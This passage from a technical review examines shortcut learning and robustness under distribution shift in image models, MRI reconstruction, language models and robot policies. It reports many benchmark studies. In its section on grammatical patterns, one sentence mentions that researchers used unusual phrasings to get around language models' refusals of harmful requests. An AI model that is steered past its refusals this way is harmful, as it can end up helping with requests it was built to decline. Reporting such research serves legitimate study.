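The experiments described so far changed what a model learns in pretraining. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) asked which failures pretraining can prevent in a model that is then fine-tuned for a task. They fitted a line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 models that others had pretrained on various datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On drawings, some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, none had more than 1.80 points of it, even though the largest had a billion parameters and pretraining data that included two billion captioned images.

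The researchers explain the difference with a simple linear classifier. Training repeatedly adjusts the classifier's weights, and each adjustment is a combination of the training inputs. If some feature is zero in every training input, its weight never changes. They prove that the result is

final weights = weights set by the fine-tuning data + the part of the starting weights that those data cannot change

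Suppose all the fine-tuning photographs were taken during the day, and one feature is active only at night. If pretraining gave this feature a useful weight, fine-tuning preserves that weight, whereas a model trained from scratch keeps the random weight it started with. Pretraining can therefore help with night-time photographs.

A spurious cue is different because it does vary in the fine-tuning data. Only one setting of the weights on such features minimizes the training error, and fine-tuning reaches it from any starting point. In the earlier example with two features, a pretrained classifier and an untrained one would both rely on the cue after fine-tuning. The proof assumes a linear model and training that continues until the error stops falling. Deep networks meet neither condition exactly, so the researchers ran experiments.

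Researchers made four altered versions of ImageNet. Two contained nothing new at test time. In one of these, a colour tint indicated the right category during training but not in the test, and in the other, how common each category was changed between training and test. The other two versions introduced something new in the test, either tints unseen in training or upside-down pictures. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained model in three different ways. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the new tints and the upside-down pictures, but almost none to the misleading tint or the change in category frequency. Varying the strength of the bias did not change this.

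Real shifts usually combine the two kinds of problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted set, then used it to sort the shifted pictures by whether they could plausibly have come from ImageNet. For drawings and other renditions, pretraining helped much more with the pictures unlike ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, it helped little with either group. They suggest that ImageNetV2 looks so much like ImageNet that extrapolation is not the main difficulty.

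The limit of 1.80 points applies to fine-tuned models. Zero-shot CLIP had a larger advantage on the same test. It never trained on ImageNet, so it cannot have learned biases specific to that dataset.

Because bias and poor extrapolation are separate problems, remedies for them should work well together. One test of this used the WILDS satellite images and measured performance on the worst region in later years. Pretraining helped, and so did retraining the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. The two methods corrected errors on mostly different images, and using both gave the highest effective robustness.

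Another experiment used the celebrity photographs in which 24 percent of women but only 2 percent of men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave it very little effective robustness. The researchers then made a tiny dataset by editing photographs so that each person appeared once with blond hair and once without. Gender, age and hairstyle therefore no longer predicted whether someone was blond. After fine-tuning on 64 of these pictures, all of women, CLIP was accurate and robust, including on men. Models trained from scratch on the edited pictures were also robust, but needed many more of them to become comparably accurate. Pretraining had already supplied the breadth, so the fine-tuning data only had to avoid the misleading link between gender and hair color.

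Pham and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained models do better on the worst group need not conflict with this. A model's worst-group accuracy can rise because the model is better overall, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured gains beyond what overall accuracy would predict. They also discuss Tu and colleagues (2020), who argued that pretrained language models can learn more from the few training examples that contradict a spurious cue. Pretraining may therefore reduce reliance on a cue when the fine-tuning data contain some exceptions. The rule of thumb that larger models and more pretraining cannot overcome bias in the fine-tuning data is useful, but the evidence for it comes mainly from image classifiers.

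### Data, size and architecture in language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each one, they measured its loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to questions in standard tests. Loss is lower when a model gives the right text a higher probability. The two losses followed a curve:

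test loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ are constants that describe the curve's shape. A change that makes a model better at everything moves it along the curve, while a change that improves test results at the same level of general ability shifts the curve itself.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Model size, the length of text a model could process at once and the training settings had almost no effect. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text through a running summary of earlier text, made little difference. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens.

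| Pretraining text | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predicted general text equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model did much better on the tests overall. Most of its advantage came from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, on which its loss was 2.24 and the C4 model's was 5.33. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational content, so it probably contains more text that resembles exam questions. The C4 model was slightly better on two tests of everyday reasoning, so the best training data depends on the test, as with the six image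 collections.

A larger model still tends to do better on the tests, but it does so by moving along the same curve. The models the researchers trained themselves were small by current standards. The researchers consider it unlikely that much larger models would behave differently, but did not test this. They also had no pair of test sets that differed by a single known shift. They note that another group changed the curve by making models deeper during training, so pretraining data may not be the only thing that can change it.

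### Varied training data for MRI

In one medical imaging study, training on varied data improved robustness instead of diluting it. Accelerated MRI shortens scans by taking fewer measurements and having a neural network reconstruct the image from them. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2024) trained three types of network to reconstruct images from a quarter of the usual measurements. They used 13 training datasets covering different scanners, body parts and viewing angles, and tested the networks on four other datasets. On those unseen datasets, the networks clearly outperformed ones trained only on brain or knee scans from fastMRI, the most widely used collection, and they matched them on fastMRI itself.

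In smaller experiments, networks trained on several kinds of scan were also more robust than networks trained on the single kind that worked best for the new data. Nguyen and colleagues had found the reverse for CLIP. Part of the explanation may be that a reconstruction network can identify the kind of scan from the measurements and adjust to it. Lin and Heckel illustrate this with removing noise from two sources that differ in noise level, where a nonlinear method can treat each source correctly but a linear one has to compromise. CLIP is also nonlinear, so this cannot explain the whole difference.

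Much of the benefit again seems to come from coverage. Combining datasets made it more likely that the training data contained an image similar to a given test image, and this similarity correlated strongly with reconstruction quality. But networks trained only on brain scans without visible disease reconstructed tumours and other abnormalities about as accurately as networks that had also trained on scans containing them. The networks only had to reproduce these features from the measurements. Recognising them as disease would be a harder test of unfamiliar cases.

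Longer training could also undo some of the robustness. When a network learned from one type of brain scan, its performance on knee scans improved for about 15 passes through the data and then fell, while its performance on brain scans continued to rise slightly. A developer who checked only brain scans would have kept training. Stopping early and using varied data both helped, but the networks often remained worse on an unseen dataset than networks trained on that dataset.

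## Tests for shortcuts in large models

Varied training data can still contain spurious cues, and a model that relies on them can score well on an ordinary test. Researchers check for this reliance by building test cases in which a suspected cue points to a wrong answer, or by removing either the cue or the features that should determine the answer. How much a shortcut matters depends on how often the cue misleads the model in ordinary use.

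### Shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). The test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the surface pattern of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat's silhouette filled with an elephant's cracked grey skin and an airplane filled with clock faces, among others. People almost always named the shape, while four image networks tended to name the texture.

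The usual measure is shape bias, which ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people had a shape bias of about 96 percent, while ResNet-50's was about 22 percent. Classifying ImageNet pictures required little knowledge of shape. Networks that processed only small patches of a picture, and so could not combine an object's parts, still did well. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet's training pictures in the styles of random paintings, texture stopped predicting the label, and ResNet-50's shape bias rose to about 81 percent without a larger network or more training pictures.

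Shape bias also rose in very large models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported a shape bias of 87 percent for a network pretrained on about four billion images, compared with 20 to 30 percent for most earlier networks. The network had more parameters and more training data than its predecessors, so the comparison does not show which of the two helped.

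Whether a model relies on texture or shape depends partly on the prompt. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) changed only the wording of the prompts given to models that answer questions about images. Shape bias varied between 49 and 72 percent, so the models could evidently extract both cues.

Classifying cats with elephant skin has no practical use, but a network that depends on texture will also struggle with drawings and cartoons, which lack the usual textures. In other tasks, such as identifying fabrics, relying on texture is appropriate.

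### Recognizing objects by outline

Shape bias is a ratio, so a model that is poor at recognizing shapes can still have a high value. A network that names the shape in nine trials out of a hundred, the texture in one, and neither in the other ninety has a shape bias of 90 percent.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports shape and texture accuracy for five high-performing networks. On pictures that showed only an object's outline filled with another object's texture, the networks identified the shape in 35 percent of trials and the texture in 27 percent. Their shape bias, the share of these correct answers that matched the shape, was therefore about 56 percent, even though they missed the shape in nearly two thirds of trials. People who were asked to identify the shape did so in 87 percent of trials. The networks received no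 such instruction, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because they identified either the shape or the texture in only 62 percent of trials.

A network can also use parts of an outline without recognizing the whole. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) found that networks of that period could use short sections of edge and the relations between neighbouring sections, but were not sensitive to how the sections fit together into an object.

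Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested newer networks in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks that differed in design and training. Some pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed a texture such as fur with no outline, or filled the frame with many small objects, which kept internal details but removed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

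Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the study attributes the gap to a structural difference between human and machine vision, not to a shortage of data or scale. Every tested network had the gap, so none was large enough, or trained broadly enough, to close it. Scale could still have narrowed it, but only a comparison by model size and training data would show whether it did. According to Voss, the study's leading hypothesis also concerns data, proposing that networks learn to rely on texture because texture and label reliably go together in large photograph collections. One proposed remedy is to train networks on synthetic three-dimensional objects before adding texture, though the study does not estimate how much this would help.

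Most photographs show texture and internal detail as well as an outline, so the silhouette result is weak evidence about average accuracy. It matters more when fog or strong backlighting hides everything but the outline.

The training objective may matter too. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) disrupted how objects looked in videos while preserving how they moved. People and signals from a region of the macaque brain that helps recognize objects generalized well to these videos, but most networks trained to classify videos did not. Networks trained to predict how a scene will develop did better, although none fully reproduced how the brain's signals changed over time.

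### Watermarks on cardboard boxes

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, discovered a shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory or its contact person. None of the test pictures of cartons do, and ResNet-50 recognized only 48 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of test pictures overall.

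The researchers put a transparent watermark on every ImageNet test picture. A network that relies on the watermark should mistake other objects for cartons and recognize real cartons more often. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost overall and gained on cartons.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy without watermark | Overall loss | Gain on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
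| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76% | 26.7 | 40 |
| Medium transformer | ImageNet | 81% | 6.7 | 26 |
| Large transformer | ImageNet | 80% | 6.1 | 34 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 81% | 14.1 | 32 |
| RegNet | A billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 83% | 6.5 | 18 |
| Large CLIP model | 400 million LAION images | 73% | 4.9 | 12 |
| Larger CLIP model | 2 billion LAION images | 78% | 3.6 | 16 |

Increasing the size of a transformer trained on ImageNet made little difference. Pretraining on Instagram images roughly halved both effects in RegNet, though that network was also trained by a different method. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so each one counts for two percentage points. The difference between the two CLIP models' gains comes from two pictures.

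The overall loss overstates reliance on the shortcut, because the watermark also covers part of each picture. A more direct measure is the average probability that a network assigns to "carton" across all the test pictures. The watermark raised this probability by 7.56 percentage points in ResNet-50 but by only 0.01 to 0.03 points in the CLIP models. CLIP therefore hardly ever mistook other things for cartons, but the watermark still helped it recognize real ones, probably because similar watermarks appear on carton pictures on the web. Li and colleagues found such pictures in LAION, a dataset of web images. Pretraining on billions of images had not removed the cue, but it made the cue much less harmful to other classifications.

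### Several shortcuts at once

Earlier sections mostly considered one spurious cue at a time. Li and colleagues studied two by pasting vehicles onto photographs of city or country scenes and adding another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Networks had to tell "urban" cars such as sedans from "country" vehicles such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the added object each independently matched the vehicle type 95 percent of the time.

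| Misleading cues | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Cues in the same proportions as in training | 97.6% |
| Background only | 82.3% |
| Added object only | 86.4% |
| Both | 28.4% |

When one cue was misleading, the network could usually still get the answer from the vehicle and the other cue. It scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing when both were misleading, as they were in one of every 400 training pictures. A test that changed only the background would therefore have missed most of the problem.

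Removing one shortcut made the other stronger. When the researchers discarded training pictures until the added object no longer predicted the vehicle, a misleading object stopped hurting accuracy, but the loss from a misleading background rose from 15 points to 60. The background still predicted the vehicle correctly in 95 percent of the remaining pictures, so the network relied on it more. Discarding about nine tenths of the pictures may also have contributed, but a method that kept them all and gave rare groups more weight still doubled the background loss, to 31 points. Balancing both cues at once reduced both losses but somewhat lowered accuracy on familiar data.

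The evidence for such trade-offs is weaker on ImageNet. Training a new final layer on pictures with altered textures reduced the accuracy lost on such pictures from 69 to 64 points. The accuracy gained by adding a watermark to pictures of cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, but that rise comes from three pictures.

Large pretrained models did not consistently trade one shortcut for another. One transformer, pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and given a new final layer for ImageNet, lost 20 points of accuracy on drawings and other renditions, while a similar network trained only on ImageNet lost 50. But it lost nearly twice as much on mismatched backgrounds, 10.4 points compared with 5.4. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the background loss to 4.4 points. The large CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data relied less than a comparable ImageNet network on watermarks and backgrounds,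 and about as much or less on texture. In these comparisons, scale reduced reliance on some shortcuts, and which ones depended partly on how developers adapted the model.

Li and colleagues propose training a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that estimates which layers to trust for a given input. On the car pictures, this cut the accuracy lost to two misleading cues from 69 points to 6. The method works only for shortcuts the developer already knows about.

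### Patterns that people cannot easily see

A watermark is easy to spot once someone looks for it, but other cues are spread across an image. Mathematically, any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad changes in light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for small sets of frequencies that were enough for a network to recognize a category. Their method divides the frequencies into blocks, tries many random selections of blocks and keeps those that give the smallest errors. It then searches within those selections using smaller blocks. Each of the six rounds keeps 60 percent of the remaining frequencies, which leaves about 5 percent at the end (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). If the network still recognizes enough pictures of a category from these frequencies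 alone, the researchers count the frequencies as a shortcut for that category.

Researchers have found shortcuts in convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. Most corresponded to textures. Relying on these shortcuts worked well on shifted test sets that preserved texture, but hurt performance on drawings and other renditions.

The filtering test shows that a few frequencies are enough for the network to classify an image, but it does not show that the network ignores the rest of an unfiltered image. The networks were trained on ImageNet, so the results also do not show whether broader pretraining would remove the shortcuts.

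In some tasks, fine patterns matter more than the shape of an object. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied several of these in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, such as classifying tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces. Networks relied mainly on a few low frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects, even though the higher frequencies were more informative. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10 percent on familiar data and by up to 40 percent on pictures with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where objects have distinct shapes, it raised accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6 percent.

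These shortcuts hurt accuracy even without a shift. Removing low frequencies also improved accuracy by up to 8 percent on ordinary photographs with new kinds of background. Pretrained models could have the same problem. Large ones could overcome it, but they needed much more computation and were sometimes significantly less accurate than a small network trained from scratch without the lowest frequencies.

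### Animals against unusual backgrounds

Test sets built around the mistakes of ImageNet models may miss shortcuts that CLIP learned from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore built a test for CLIP called CounterAnimal, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). It divides real photographs of each of 45 kinds of animal into a group with a common background and a group with a less common one. One CLIP model recognized about 98 percent of polar bears on snow but 71 percent of those on grass.

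CLIP models with different designs and training data all did worse on the unusual backgrounds, though larger networks did better than smaller ones. Adding training data without improving its quality did not reliably help, but filtering the data more carefully did. These data results agree with the earlier evidence that the choice of images matters more than their number. The watermark results, however, do not clearly show a similar benefit from model size.

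ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP on this test, but the comparison is biased against CLIP because the researchers chose pairs of backgrounds between which a CLIP model's accuracy dropped sharply. ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-50 in the same way. Comparisons among CLIP models are more informative. Animals in unusual places do occur in ordinary use, unlike cats with elephant skin, but the losses on these selected pairs will be larger than on a random sample of wildlife photographs.

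### Word overlap in language models

Language models can learn similar shortcuts from text. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. In its training data, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows. This was true of 2,158 such pairs and false of 261, so a model that only checked for overlap would be right on about 89 percent of them.

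The HANS test set contains sentence pairs in which all the words of one sentence appear in the other, but the longer sentence does not imply the shorter one. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" in order, but does not imply that the actor danced. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept. BERT scored 84 percent on MultiNLI but below 20 percent on these HANS pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent. It did much better after similar pairs were added to its training data, so it was able to learn the distinction.

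Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that models with more pretraining, such as RoBERTa, did better on HANS because they generalized better from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers removed these counterexamples, accuracy on HANS fell sharply, while accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed. Longer fine-tuning also helped, because models took longer to learn the counterexamples than the common cases.

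Scale reduced reliance on this shortcut, but only because the data contained some evidence against it. The sentences in HANS come from templates and are more uniform than ordinary writing, but the problem they test is realistic, since a summary or search result can reuse a document's words while changing their meaning.

### Shortcuts in prompts and instructions

Users of newer language models often put a few solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted a cue in these examples, for instance a word that appeared only with one answer, then tested models on cases where the word appeared but the correct answer was different. Larger models were more likely to follow the cue. A model that is better at learning from a prompt will also be better at picking up accidental patterns in it, and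 with only a few examples the planted word may look like part of the task. The experiment therefore measures a risk in writing prompts more than a fixed association learned in pretraining.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six kinds of shortcut, including negation, the position of information, writing style and the three forms of word overlap in HANS. Larger models were more likely to use shortcuts, whether or not they were given solved examples. Asking models to reason step by step considerably reduced shortcut use. A model that can avoid a shortcut may therefore still use it when it answers immediately, so testing with only one prompting method may underestimate the model's competence.

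Models can also learn to treat a grammatical pattern as a cue to a question's topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on data in which each topic had its own sentence patterns. The models then did poorly when a familiar question used another topic's pattern. They sometimes gave the expected answer to a nonsensical question with the right grammar. Using existing instruction data, the researchers found the same kind of error in larger models, including GPT-4o. This error matters in ordinary use because people phrase the same request in many ways. The researchers also used unusual phrasings to get around models' refusals of harmful requests.

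These studies appeared between 2023 and 2025, and some tested older models, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. They show that a larger model can rely on a cue more than a smaller one does, especially when it has to infer the task from a short prompt.

### Robots trained on pooled data

A robot policy is a model that converts camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers train general-purpose policies on collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million recorded robot movements from dozens of datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that such collections are large but fragmented. Each dataset covers a narrow range of scenes and tasks and differs greatly from the others.

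Suppose one laboratory films robots from above as they pick up cups, and another films them from the side as they open drawers. A policy trained on both sets of recordings can ignore the instruction, because the camera angle reveals which task to do. If the robot is then filmed from above and asked to open a drawer, it may reach for a cup. Ten times as many recordings from each laboratory would leave this shortcut intact, but recordings of both tasks from both angles would remove it, even if there were fewer of them.

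Xing and colleagues support this account with theory and with experiments in simulation and on real robots. Policies relied less on irrelevant features when the individual datasets were more varied and overlapped more with one another. Where collecting new recordings was impractical, altering existing ones to break the link between scene and task also helped. The number of datasets in a collection is therefore a poor measure of its breadth if each task appears in only one kind of scene. This shortcut matters in ordinary use because a robot in a new home or factory will often have to do a familiar task in a scene that its training data associate with a different task.

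## Language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

Most developers of large language models keep their training data private, so outside researchers cannot remove a suspected cue from the data and retrain the model. Instead, they often test the finished model by taking a task it does well, changing the task in a way that leaves the required skill the same, and seeing whether accuracy falls. Accuracy should stay about the same if the model has learned the skill, and fall if it has learned something narrower, such as the answers to common questions.

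Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a brittle skill. The model may have memorised some of the original questions, which would have inflated its original score. The change may also have made the task harder or the question ambiguous, which could lower anyone's score.

### Addition in base 9

Addition in base 9 follows the same procedure as in base 10, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten, because base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8. To add 35 and 48 in base 10, a person adds 5 and 8 to get thirteen, writes 3 and carries 1. The next column makes 8, so the answer is 83. In base 9, the person writes 4 and carries 1, because thirteen is nine plus four. The next column again makes 8, so the answer is 84.

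Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call this a counterfactual task, because it keeps the reasoning but changes a condition that writers usually take for granted. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. To check that a model understood the new condition, they also asked it for the next number in a sequence. In base 9, for instance, 40 comes after 38. The table shows how accurately GPT-4 added two-digit numbers when told to work step by step, with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

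| Base | Next-number check | Addition, no examples | Addition, 1 example | Addition, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Unfamiliarity is a more likely explanation for the errors than the length of the answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered sums may be slightly harder, since answers have more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10. But answers in base 8 are even longer, and GPT-4 did better on those.

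A single example raised accuracy on base 8 addition from 60 to 97 percent. That gain is too large for a model that could not add in base 8 at all, so some of the original errors came from failing to apply a skill the model already had. In bases 9, 11 and 16, however, a gap of more than 10 points remained even after 16 examples.

The other ten tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted what 73.5 percent of short Python programs would do, but only 24.8 percent when told that lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8 to 53.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped places, although it always gave the correct starting squares for the pieces. Accuracy fell less, from 98.8 to 82.7 percent, on logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense.

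On most tasks, the models that did better under the usual conditions also did better under the altered ones, much as in the comparisons of image models. An exception was placing objects on a grid with the compass directions reversed, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98 to 9 percent while PaLM 2's rose from 84 to 91. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

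### Rare answers and rare versions of a task

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting likely text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that models would do worse when the correct answer was unlikely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They found, for example, that models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

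They also expected models to do worse on rare versions of a task. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png" with a shift of 13 and "omf" with a shift of 12. Both shifts are equally simple, but a shift of 13 is much more common on the internet. The models of 2023 were much better at common versions of some tasks than at rare ones.

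A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The model had little trouble with the rare versions. It formed acronyms correctly 99.9 percent of the time from the second letters of words and 100 percent of the time from the first letters. However, its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable.

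Near-perfect scores can also hide a difference between common and rare versions of a task. When sorting was made harder by using only words that began with "i", o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens on the rare acronyms than on the common ones, although its accuracy was almost the same.

Some sensitivity to probability is reasonable, because a person decoding a message can often correct a slip when the result is not a word, and this helps more with ordinary sentences than with unlikely ones. But careful decoding works on any message, so a model with 47 percent accuracy carried out a simple procedure unreliably. The gains over earlier models came with a new kind of training, so they are not clear evidence that size or broader pretraining helps.

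### A new copy of a school mathematics test

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Developers have widely used it to measure reasoning, but the questions are on the web, so a model may have trained on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took the same approach that Recht and colleagues had taken with ImageNet. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept this new test, GSM1k, private.

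"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports three checks that its new problems were no harder than those in GSM8K. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people in another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

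Some newer models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems. The gap appeared in Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, but leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no gap.

A model can memorise much of a test and still score only slightly higher on it than on new problems. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of problems it has never seen. If it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the old test, it will score 82 percent on that test, because it could have solved most of the memorised problems anyway. It would have to memorise 40 percent of the test to score 88 percent. The score on new problems is therefore the better measure of competence, and it was often respectable. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6 percent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

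Zhang and colleagues found that models with larger gaps tended to assign higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions, which is a sign of having trained on them. But the relationship was loose, and one of the models with the largest gaps assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few of the questions, had almost no gap. Developers can also fit a model to a test indirectly, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

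The leading models may have shown no gap because they had learned to solve such problems in general, or because their developers had kept the test out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This is some evidence that stronger models depend less on having seen the test, although the researchers could not separate the effects of size, data and training method.

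### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, including small open models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. Across the 50 tests, the best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

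*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) used this paper as a case study in why such research needs basic statistical analysis. For example, if a model has an independent 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. Across 50 such tests, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone. Real questions vary in difficulty, which narrows the expected range, but ranges of 12 or 15 points are still weak evidence that changing the numbers affects accuracy.

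The general drop is harder to dismiss, because 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical new version. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so these 21 results are not independent. If the originals were slightly easier than the new versions, almost every model would appear to get worse. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing numbers of similar size.

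The largest drop in accuracy, up to 65 percent, came from adding a clause that seemed relevant but was not meant to affect the answer. Some such clauses can be ambiguous. Suppose Ana picks 20 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and the question asks how many she has. If the question adds that four of them are smaller than usual, the answer is clearly still 35. If it adds that four are rotten, a careful reader might subtract them.

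*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a retest on leading models from 2026. The drop in accuracy was drastically smaller without the questions in which the added detail could affect the calculation. The post concludes that most of the apparent failures were reasonable responses to details that might matter. Ambiguity may not fully explain the 2024 results, because Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the models they tested still struggled after seeing solved examples with similar irrelevant details. But the 2024 results no longer support a general claim that language models cannot reason. Results from newer models call for some caution, because developers may have trained them on the GSM-Symbolic questions, which have been public since 2024.

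### Rewording, conflicting instructions and impossible premises

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) presents a broader set of alterations to the same 100 problems. A language model generated candidates with increasingly large changes, and 4,473 of them passed automatic checks. The tested models were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, all well behind the leading models of the time. In the table, the scores for altered problems weight larger changes more heavily.

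| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Different wording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Different layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Non-essential background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
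| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The two stronger models performed almost as well after changes of wording, layout or context. This is good evidence that they are robust to superficial changes, but weaker evidence that they can solve new problems. All of these changes kept the original numbers and answer, so a model that had memorised the answer could also pass.

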